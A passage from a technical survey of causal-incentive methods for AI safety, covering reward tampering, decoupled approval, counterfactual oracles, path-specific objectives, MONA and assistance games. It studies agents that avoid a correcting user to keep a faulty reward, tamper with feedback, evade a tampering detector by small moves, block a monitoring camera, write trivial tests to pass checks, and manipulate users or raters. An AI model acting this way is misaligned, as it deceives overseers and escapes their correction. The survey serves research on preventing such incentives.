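Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner suggest the related question of whether the agent would act differently if its decision could not affect X. The recommender would act differently. If users stayed neutral whatever they saw, it would show the apolitical post, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Their approach leads to the same test on the graph.

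The proof that the test is sound is short. If the decision cannot affect X, changing the decision does not change X. If X cannot affect the utility, changing X does not change the utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues take any path from the decision through X to a utility. They build a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The decision can be 0 or 1, and the utility equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after the decision 0, the utility would be 0. X therefore has an instrumental control incentive in this model.

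The incentive need not be to do something harmful. For example, a penalty of 0.5 for leaving the user polarised makes the recommender show the apolitical post, which earns 0.5. The same post would have earned 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 if the user had been polarised, so her opinion still has an instrumental control incentive, but now the incentive is to keep her neutral. Farquhar and colleagues want to avoid this kind of incentive too, and a later section explains how they train an agent without it.

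An agent can also affect a variable without having an incentive to control it. If late-night posts keep users awake but tiredness has no effect on clicks, the recommender has no instrumental control incentive over their sleep, though it may still disrupt their sleep as a side effect.

Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive to influence one variable offers little assurance if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, suppose a recommender gains clicks by making users angry, and the posts that anger users most also polarise them. It will then tend to polarise users even if their opinions have no effect on clicks.

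### Several decisions and several agents

The four tests assume the diagram contains only one decision. One decision is enough for a model that makes a prediction, or for a recommender that chooses one post for each user. There are two ways to extend the tests to an agent that makes many decisions, such as a recommender that chooses ten posts in a row.

Designers can treat the agent's whole policy as one decision, but they then cannot tell which of its choices an incentive belongs to. They can instead fix the policy for every decision except one, as Farquhar and colleagues do with the policy the agent expects to follow later.

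The result can depend on the policy that they fix. Suppose polarisation lasts and the recommender is choosing the first of ten posts:

| First post | If the other nine are political | If the other nine are apolitical |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 8 | 2.6 |
| Apolitical | 7.7 | 5 |

If the later posts are political, the recommender should start with a political one. If the later posts are apolitical, it should keep the user neutral, because polarised users rarely click on apolitical posts. Opinion has an instrumental control incentive in both cases, but the recommender benefits from influencing it in opposite directions.

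Fixing the other decisions can also be unrealistic, because an agent that gained a new observation or new powers would probably change its later decisions too. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that handle several decisions directly. In a 2022 paper, Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt give a complete test for value of information when a single agent makes several decisions, provided the agent remembers enough of what it did and saw earlier. Everitt, Fox and colleagues leave general tests for the other incentives to future work.

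When there are other agents, more information can make an agent worse off if an adversary finds out and becomes more cautious. Agents can also behave as if they had an incentive that the single-agent test does not detect. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, one part of the system, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, scores them. The actor is trained to get high scores, and the critic is trained to make its scores predict the real reward. No arrow runs from the state to the score, so the test detects no instrumental control incentive on the state. But if the critic predicts well, actions that change the state in rewarding ways get high scores, so the actor chooses them as if it were trying to control the state.

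In 2023, Lewis Hammond and colleagues introduced causal games, which are causal diagrams for several agents, with each decision and utility assigned to one of them. The same year, James Fox and colleagues extended the theory to agents that forget things.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the models in another way. Their version can limit an agent's choices, for example by preventing a consumer from spending more than she has. It also lets modellers join small models into larger ones and repeat them over time. It can represent how an agent forms its memories, instead of assuming that the agent updates its beliefs rationally. So far they have defined it only for a single agent.

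### What the analysis assumes about the agent

All four definitions refer to optimal policies, so they describe an agent that succeeds in maximising its objective. They also treat the agent as if it knew the functions and probabilities in the model. A recommender that never recommended a political post could not discover that polarising users would increase its reward, although its diagram would still show the incentive.

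The agent does not need a deeper understanding of its situation. A recommender could try each post on a few thousand users and learn that political posts get 0.8 clicks and apolitical ones 0.5, without representing anyone's opinion. The assumption may fit more capable agents better. According to the Causal Incentives Working Group, Jon Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to keep performing well when conditions change. A later section covers whether trained agents behave as the diagrams predict.

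The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It looks the same whether polarising a user doubles the click rate or raises it by a thousandth, even though designers might reasonably ignore the smaller effect.

Finally, the tests assume that the functions in the model stay the same when circumstances change. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. In that diagram, no path runs from the post through the user's changed opinion to the reward, so by the test the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. But they warned that the prediction must not include the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinion.

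Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, explain how the test can mislead designers who ignore this warning. For each variable, they add a second node for the function that sets it, and they draw an arrow between two of these nodes wherever changing one function would change the other. Designers commonly train click predictors on data from past users, so if people reacted differently to the posts, their clicks would differ and so would the predictor. An arrow therefore runs from the function for the user's changed opinion to the function for the reward, although the original diagram does not connect the two. Kenton and colleagues conclude that designers can trust the graphical tests only when no such arrows run into the functions of variables other than the decision. A later section covers how designers can obtain a correct diagram.

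## Training methods that remove an unwanted incentive

Designers can remove an agent's incentive to control a variable by cutting every causal path from its decision through that variable to its reward. They usually can't cut these paths in the world itself. For example, a political post will still affect the people who read it. But they can change how they calculate the training signal so that effects along these paths don't count. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which leave different causal links out of the calculation.

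### Judging the future by the current reward function

One method is meant for agents that could rewrite the program that computes their reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in a small grid world. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and earns

reward = θ_D × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_R × (rocks in the goal area)

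The designers want only diamonds, so the intended values are θ_D = 1 and θ_R = −1. By mistake, the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. Two squares on the grid switch the values between 1 and −1 when the agent steps on them. A user stands on another square and corrects both values if the agent visits her.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets the rewards for diamonds and rocks to 1 each and then collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives a reward of 3 per step, although the intended reward function would give −1.

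An agent can increase its later reward by changing the reward function that will be used to calculate it. Designers can remove this incentive by having the agent score its predictions about the future with its current reward function. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ), where the function may be different at each later step t. Under current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ), so it gains nothing by changing later values of θ.

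A longer path remains, in which today's action can change tomorrow's reward function, which changes tomorrow's action and therefore the states that today's function scores. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its reward function, so in the grid world it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also remove this path by having the agent plan as if today's function would determine all its later actions. That agent has no reason to avoid the user or step on the switches, and in the grid world it collects diamonds as intended.

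Designers may still prefer an agent that protects its reward function if they worry more about accidental damage than about being unable to correct it. Their choice of learning algorithm may also determine whether the agent does this, without their noticing. Q-learning estimates the value of acting optimally from the next state onwards, and it may naturally ignore future changes to the reward. Some variants of SARSA, which estimates the value of what the agent will actually do next, may take those changes into account.

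The result depends on two arrows being absent from the causal diagram. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. This would be false if other people could read the reward function and the agent could win their cooperation by changing it. Second, the reward function must score states of the world, not its own future contents.

The method also does not protect the information that the reward function receives. If a self-driving car earns reward when its GPS shows the destination, a bug that makes the GPS show the destination early earns the same reward without any change to the reward function. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A model that predicts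 future observations well still has to keep track of the real diamonds, because the pictures can come off again. The drawback is that the reward function has to correctly interpret the agent's beliefs, which may be the internal state of a neural network.

### Rating an action that the agent did not take

When people supply the reward, an agent may be able to tamper with their feedback. One impractical solution is for the agent to describe each action to a supervisor and wait for her rating before acting, so that the action can't affect its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that gives similar protection without the wait.

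At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. The rating accounts for the long-term consequences of the rated action, so the agent can maximise immediate ratings alone (γ = 0). Training uses the rating to change only the probability of the rated action, not that of the action carried out. This prevents an action from influencing its own rating by corrupting the feedback.

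Suppose useful work deserves a rating of 1. The agent can also press a button that deserves a rating of 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. With a policy that chooses each action half the time, the average ratings are:

| Action that the rating trains | Rating of the action taken | Rating of a separately drawn action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 10 | 5 |

In the last column, the agent has pressed the button in half the cases whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by an average of 5 and work keeps its 1-point lead.

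The general proof takes one line. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy in proportion to the rating times ∇log π(k|s), where k is the action in the question. If tampering adds c to the supervisor's true rating δ, the expected change is

E[δ ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k|s)]

The second term splits into a product because the agent draws its two actions independently. The product's second factor is always zero because the action probabilities sum to 1. The agent therefore learns, on average, what it would have learned from honest ratings.

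The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. An agent that persuaded its supervisor that one particular action was good would break this assumption, and Uesato and colleagues accept that many realistic kinds of tampering break it too. But some assumption is unavoidable, because no algorithm could learn anything if tampering replaced every rating with the same number.

The method was tested in a three-dimensional game where the agent collects apples. The game stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. A neural network trained on the true rewards served as the supervisor and did not penalise tampering.

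| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval did about as well as one could hope, since even the agent in the last row, which had nothing to gain from the blocks, disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes. Most of the improvement came from short-sightedness alone. The agent that learned from approval of its own actions threw a block when it came across one but did not look for them. A second version of decoupled approval, based on Q-learning, tampered in 12 percent of episodes, compared with 26 percent without decoupling.

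The detector failed because the agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. This supports removing the incentive instead of penalising the behaviour. However, each figure is an average over only two training runs, and the simulated supervisor knew the game far better than a person is likely to know a real workplace.

### Predictions that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. It can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. Suppose someone asks how many customers will withdraw their savings from a bank next week. If nobody read the forecast, the number would be 100, but a published forecast of 5,000 might start a panic and come true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would choose whichever forecast was most likely to be right, even if that forecast ruined the bank.

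Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read what it says. A separate mechanism occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. Uesato and colleagues describe a design in which training uses only answers that no supervisor has seen. An answer used in training therefore can't influence its readers and so change the outcome that determines its score, which makes 100 the oracle's best forecast for the bank.

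*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the oracle plans with, so real users need not lose any answers. The paper also notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false, because they intend to act on them. A counterfactual oracle suits them because it predicts what will happen if nobody heeds the warning. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after she reads the answer.

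Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to a reward function that people update over time. Their agent maximises the reward function that the user's updates would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid world, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the program to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds whatever happens to the actual program.

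Such an agent can still have a reason to learn more about that hypothetical reward function. This is usually welcome, but it could also lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. For example, if the user changes the reward because of something the agent has just done, the agent could treat the change as irrelevant.

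### Path-specific objectives

An agent can do harm by manipulating things other than its feedback, such as people's political opinions or share prices. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if a reward for it is hard to specify, and manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" gives several reasons why a state may be subtle. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. If the state is the reward program, an agent that has changed the program may escape any penalty for doing so. The law may forbid a reward, as it might forbid rewarding an agent for moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, in the way that judges apply the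 law without regard to the political consequences.

A path-specific objective counts only the effects that do not pass through the delicate state. Let Z be the delicate state, let ā be some default action, and let Z(ā) be the values that Z would take if the agent chose the default. An action a then scores

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

This is the expected utility if everything else responds to a, but the delicate state develops as it would have after ā. The calculation removes the diagram's arrows to later delicate states from both the agent's actions and the rest of the environment. If the arrows from the rest of the environment stayed, a recommender could still gain by steering a user into a discussion group whose members would change her mind.

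In the recommender example, the delicate state is the user's opinion, and the default is the apolitical post, which leaves her neutral. With her opinion held at neutral, the political post scores 0.4 and the apolitical one 0.5, so the recommender shows the apolitical post. Ordinary training would lead it to show the political one. The designers don't have to decide how many clicks a polarised user is worth, and the recommender has no incentive to keep the user neutral, which a penalty would create.

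The recommender still responds to opinions it did not cause. If a user arrives already polarised and would remain so after an apolitical post, the political post scores 0.8 and the apolitical one 0.2, so the recommender shows her the political post.

Designers have to estimate what Z would have been, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it:

| Baseline | Value given to the delicate state | What the designers need |
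|---|---|---|
| Policy | What would follow if a trusted policy chose the actions | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | What a chosen rule predicts from the present state | Knowledge of how the state tends to change |
| Fixed | Its present value | A record of that value, and grounds to expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as rules of thumb. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the action being evaluated, because that would restore the path. Several of the other methods are special cases. For example, current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function at its present value, and decoupled approval uses a second draw from the agent's own policy as its baseline.

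The choice of baseline can change what the recommender does. Suppose that during an election campaign a fraction q of neutral users would become polarised whatever they saw. A fixed baseline doesn't include this effect, so the apolitical post still scores higher. Under a state baseline that includes the campaign, the political post scores 0.4 + 0.4q and the apolitical one 0.5 − 0.3q, so the political post scores higher when q exceeds 1/7, or about 14 percent. Designers who use path-specific objectives don't have to judge which opinions are good, but they still have to judge which changes in opinion count as natural.

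### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short route.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a reward of 10. To measure the harm, the researchers also scored it on a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives it −1. The path-specific agent was never given this corrected reward. With the person's position held fixed on the path, the short way is worth nothing, so the agent goes the long way and scores 1 on both rewards.

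Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent choose a random action 10 percent of the time. It sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, and after that it takes the short way. It averages 1.43 on the written reward and 0.9 on the corrected one. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, because an agent that still went the long way would score lower even on the corrected reward. But the example also shows how little the method requires of an agent, since neither reward gives it a reason to pull the person out of the water.

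### Why stability is a separate assumption

An agent trained with a path-specific objective can still affect the delicate state as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if such unmotivated influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet.

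They tested what happens without stability in a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Twenty copies of the environment ran at once, and every ten steps the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. This selection rewards a recommender for making its users more predictable.

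The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. They applied the path-specific objective to the scores that determined which recommenders survived. Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

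Preferences still drifted under all three baselines. They drifted even when recommendations were random, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one, even if its only incentive is to predict users' tastes, because it repeatedly shows each user the same topics.

The simulation assumes that preferences are unstable, so it provides no evidence about real users. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. They add that this stability would fail if the content a user finds most interesting also happened to radicalise her. One harmful example can show that a state is unstable, but no test can cover every ordinary way of influencing it. Designers also have to identify the delicate states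 in advance, and to estimate effects along chosen paths they need assumptions that experiments alone cannot supply.

### MONA: removing the reward for long plans

Delicate states are harder to protect when nobody knows which ones a capable agent might exploit. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, therefore cuts paths according to when their effects arrive, so designers don't have to list the variables. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return through two or more steps that would not have earned it separately. For example, an early step might weaken a check so that a later step can pass it.

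In state s, an ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]

where the second term is the value of everything that may follow. MONA replaces this term with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are worth taking.

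Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that, at each step, an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on all subsequent states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the state its action immediately produces and on that step's reward and approval. The proof applies the graphical test. For an ordinary agent, a path runs from the action through each later state to a later reward. For a MONA agent, later rewards are not utilities of the present decision, so no path through the later states ends in a utility.

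MONA removes the recommender's incentive to polarise users today to get more clicks from them tomorrow. This would not be enough to make it choose the apolitical post, since even a short-sighted recommender prefers the political one. The overseer's approval would also have to favour the apolitical post by more than 0.3. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its present action.

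### Tests of MONA

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for each programming problem, and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the tests it passed. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well to leave room for improvement.

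Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already in order, and its code passed by returning the list unchanged. Under MONA, the model received the same rewards for each step, but the reward for the code no longer influenced how it learned to write tests. It earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The result held across ten training runs with each method.

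The second experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get both boxes into the hole, for a total reward of 2, by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that did the task as intended. With this approval, a fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over longer horizons learned to block the camera. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. They also started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training made it stop. This is evidence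 that the method changes what training reinforces, rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

In a third experiment, on loan applications, a monitor was meant to stop the model from using applicants' nationality. The model learned to do so anyway under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

These experiments support the theorem's central claim, but the researchers designed each one so that hacking required an early step to prepare for a later one. In the programming task, a model could also cheat in one step by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which MONA does not address. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

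They also warn that the behaviour can still occur after the incentive is removed. A short-sighted agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good in itself, and then be in a position to take the second.

### What the overseer's approval may depend on

MONA can lose its protection if the approval depends on what the agent achieves. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model completed the task after each first step, and the outcome determined the approval. The trained model could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to influence the frozen copy instead, and nationality again affected the decisions.

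Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for the overseer to decide which actions to approve. In the safest, she approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. This is very restrictive, so they expect it will often be better for her to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. She could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might notice a hidden hack and correctly predict a high reward without telling her why. In the least safe option, she waits for the real outcome and bases her approval on that, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

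Mathematically, if the approval equals the return that an expert would go on to get, MONA's policy gets at least as much return as the expert and can get more, because it picks the best next step at every point where the expert might have picked a worse one. If the approval equals the best possible return, MONA finds the best possible policy. But that policy is best only by the reward used in training, so an overseer who predicted that reward perfectly would also approve of every hack that increases it.

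An overseer who can't foresee the value of a harmful plan will often miss the value of an excellent one too. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players first took one of its moves, move 37 of the second game, for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In 2025 they thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring for those. They proposed MONA for much more capable systems, and for cases where developers cannot tolerate even rare failures that a monitor might miss.

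Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined where the approval comes from. He first checked the data the MONA team had released from training neural networks on the camera task. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent, while MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent. This check confirms the original results but does not independently replicate them.

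Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so longer training could still produce either a competent agent or one that blocks the camera.

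## How the approaches overlap and what each assumes

Heath's version of MONA belongs to two approaches because it puts a learned model of approval inside a method that removes an incentive. Designers often combine the approaches this way, and diagrams that use the same symbols make it easier to see what they are combining. Everitt and colleagues drew ordinary reinforcement learning, reward modelling and assistance games in one notation in their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks.

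### Three frameworks in one notation

Each diagram has a state Sₜ, an action Aₜ and a reward Rₜ at every step t, and the state and action affect the next state. The frameworks differ in what else affects the reward. Θ stands for what the human wants.

| Framework | Reward at step t | How the human's preferences affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | R(Sₜ) | They don't appear in the diagram |
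| Reward modelling | M(Sₜ; D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁) | Through the feedback D |
| Assistance game | R(Sₜ; Θ) | Directly |

In the second row, M is the reward model, fitted to all the feedback so far. A person produces each piece of feedback from her preferences and from what the agent has done:

Dₜ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ; Θ)

In an assistance game, the human also acts in the environment, so the next state depends on her action as well as the agent's. The agent sees her actions but never the reward. As Everitt and colleagues note, it may not know how much reward it has earned even at the end of the episode.

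Suppose a robot tidies a room by pushing the mess under a rug. In reward modelling, the robot's reward depends on ratings, so if the rater doesn't look under the rug, the reward model can learn to score the hidden mess as highly as a clean floor. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the room itself and on what the human wants, so the robot gains nothing by hiding the mess.

The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive leads to the same conclusion. In reward modelling, a path runs from the agent's action through the feedback to later rewards, so the agent may have an incentive to influence the feedback. In an assistance game, the human's answer to a question affects the reward only through what the agent does next. According to Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering, if every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, the agent's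 only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. The agent therefore has a reason to ask a clear question but not to elicit a flattering answer. Some human actions, such as moving a box, also change the state directly, and the agent can have other reasons to influence those.

This protection depends on the assumption that nothing the agent does affects Θ, so the diagram has no arrow from the agent's actions to Θ. If the agent can change what the human wants, and the reward follows her new preferences, a path runs from action to preferences to reward. The agent can then increase its reward by making her easier to please.

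Designers also can't compute the reward in an assistance game while a real person uses the system, because only that person knows Θ. To train an assistant, they need a simulated human whose goal they know, like the one in the Minecraft experiment. The training reward is therefore a proxy, and its quality depends on the simulation.

A diagram can fail to show a problem if it divides the variables too coarsely. For example, the path for reward tampering appears only if the modeller separates the reward function from the rest of the state. Everitt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between detail and the big picture.

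### What each approach assumes

All the approaches inherit some assumptions from the MDP, which Everitt and colleagues list in their paper on reward tampering: time divides into steps, the agent can freely choose its actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that stay the same over time. They consider these assumptions reasonable for agents in the physical world, but are more doubtful that the reward an agent receives will match the one its designers intended. The approaches differ in how they try to make the two match.

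The table gives assistance games their own rows because they make different demands from reward models.

| Assumption about | Approach | What has to be true | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the objective | Written reward | Designers can write down what they want | The agent scores well by doing something else, like the boat in CoastRunners |
| | Reward model | People recognise good behaviour when they see it | The model rewards what looks good |
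| | Assistance game | The goals that the agent considers include the right one | The agent becomes confident of a wrong goal |
| | Causal methods | The reward is sound once the harmful paths are gone | The agent pursues a poor goal without manipulating anyone |
| Human behaviour | Written reward | Designers notice mistakes and correct them | A faulty reward stays in use |
| | Reward model | People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model | The model treats people's errors as preferences |
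| | Assistance game | The agent knows how the human's actions depend on her goals | It misreads her actions, perhaps including an order to stop |
| | Causal methods | Designers can estimate how people would change without the agent's influence | The baseline is wrong, so the agent favours the wrong actions |
| Environment | Written reward | The reward suits every situation the agent meets | The agent drives through lava that nobody mentioned |
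| | Reward model | New behaviour resembles what raters have judged | Scores for unfamiliar behaviour are unreliable |
| | Assistance game | The agent can't change what the human wants | It can gain by making her easier to please |
| | Causal methods | The diagram includes every relevant route | The incentive remains along a route that nobody drew |
| The agent's optimisation | Written reward | The agent can't change the reward program or its inputs | Reward tampering |
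| | Reward model | Raters correct errors before the agent exploits them | Reward hacking |
| | Assistance game | The agent plans well under uncertainty | It acts on its best guess when it should ask |
| | Causal methods | Influence that the agent has no incentive to exert is harmless | Side effects damage the delicate state |

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. Everitt and colleagues point out in their paper on agent incentives that many causal relationships follow from the design of the agent and its objective. A recommender's designers know which numbers enter its reward because they wrote the code, but they know much less about how the posts it recommends affect people's opinions.

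### The recommender under three designs

Designers who write the reward could penalise the recommender for changing the user's preferences. In a post on incentives and reward hacking, Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider penalising the difference between the user's actual preferences and those she would have had if the recommender had done nothing or taken some safe action. Calculating this penalty requires a causal model of how recommended posts affect her preferences. According to Ward and colleagues, other researchers have inferred such a model from a user's interactions with a recommender, but only in a toy environment.

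The penalty also gives the recommender an incentive to keep the user's preferences close to the baseline. Suppose she keeps reading only about football in the baseline, but has actually become interested in chess. If this counts as a change in her preferences, the recommender can reduce its penalty by hiding posts about chess.

Designers could learn the reward by asking users to rate their feeds. A user has to read a feed before she can rate it, so the feed can change her rating. Suppose the political feed polarises everyone who reads it. A neutral user would rate the apolitical feed 7 out of 10 and the political feed 5, but a polarised user would rate the political feed 9. Users are already polarised when they rate the political feed, so the reward model learns a score of 9 for it and 7 for the apolitical feed, and the recommender shows the political feed. Ward and colleagues point out that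 this incentive exists even in a single interaction, although it is stronger in longer ones.

Designers could give the rater a second AI system that warns her about manipulation. Recursive reward modelling takes a similar approach, as does debate, in which two systems argue and the one that convinces the human earns the reward. Such help can make deception harder, but a path still runs from the recommender's behaviour through the rater's preferences to her feedback. The helper's advice adds another path, so the recommender may have an incentive to deceive the helper too. Ward and colleagues also worry that the two systems might cooperate to manipulate the rater. They find a similar problem when the rater can inspect the network's internal workings, which the network may then have an incentive to obscure.

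In an assistance game, the recommender would treat the user's clicks as evidence of what she wants. Suppose it assumes that her opinions never change and considers only two possibilities. Either she has always been keen on politics and clicks on political posts at a rate of 0.8, or she is neutral and clicks on them at a rate of 0.4. The user is in fact neutral at first, but the recommender shows her ten political posts, which polarise her, and she clicks on eight. That result is about 28 times as likely if she was keen all along. If the recommender started with equal odds, it now assigns that possibility a probability of about 97 percent, so it has little reason to ask her.

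A better model would allow the user's opinions to change. The designers would then have to decide whether to base the reward on her original preferences or her new ones. If they use the new ones, the recommender can gain by polarising her. Using the original ones means adopting part of the causal approach.

A path-specific objective would make the recommender prefer the apolitical post. But the designers have to recognise opinion as a delicate state and estimate how often users would click on a political post if it didn't polarise them. Unlike the penalty, this design gives the recommender no reason to stop the user from developing new interests.

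However, the recommender is still maximising clicks, so it will show posts that people click on and later regret reading. Ward and colleagues add that path-specific objectives don't prevent echo chambers or filter bubbles. For example, a user who arrives polarised will see only political posts. The designers could add a penalty for this, but that could bring back the incentive to control her preferences.

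### Learned rewards that also remove a path

Causal methods don't supply an objective, so designers have to combine them with a reward from another source. For example, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user's preferences instead of for real clicks. This reward is learned, and Farquhar and colleagues also classify it as a path-specific objective with a fixed baseline, because changes in the user's opinion don't affect the calculation. The recommender still has an incentive to find posts the user would like, because those have more predicted clicks.

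Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own, to keep the effects of earlier posts out of the predictions. But the predictions would include the effect of the post itself. In the running example, a single political post polarises the user before she clicks, so the model would learn a click rate of 0.8, and the recommender would still choose the political post. The designers would need evidence from before she reads it, such as her answer when asked which topics she wants to see.

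Freezing the model also prevents people from correcting it, so the recommender could exploit the model's errors, as some of the Pong agents did. But updating the model can restore the path that freezing removed, because later feedback can depend on how the recommender has affected the person giving it. Designers have to decide whether uncorrectable errors or the agent's influence on people is the greater risk.

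The approval in MONA can be hand-written or learned, as Heath's was. Either way, the agent's behaviour depends on the approval being right. A hand-written approval can omit something important, and a learned one can reproduce the raters' mistakes.

Written and learned rewards overlap too. Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and a more recent method uses people's preferences to correct the written reward.

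### Repairing a written reward with preferences

A written reward can be right in most situations and badly wrong in a few. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction g to add to it:

r(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Each round of preference-based reward repair trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It then fits a neural network that corrects the reward to all the comparisons collected so far. The reward stays fixed while each policy trains, but people can correct it between rounds.

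For a trajectory τ, let g(τ) be the discounted sum of the corrections along it. Let D⁺ be the pairs of trajectories that the written reward ranks in the same order as the rater, and D⁻ the remaining pairs. When every comparison has a winner, τ*, the loss is

L(g) = L_pref + (λ₁/|D⁺|) Σ [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + (λ₂/|D⁻|) Σ g(τ*)²

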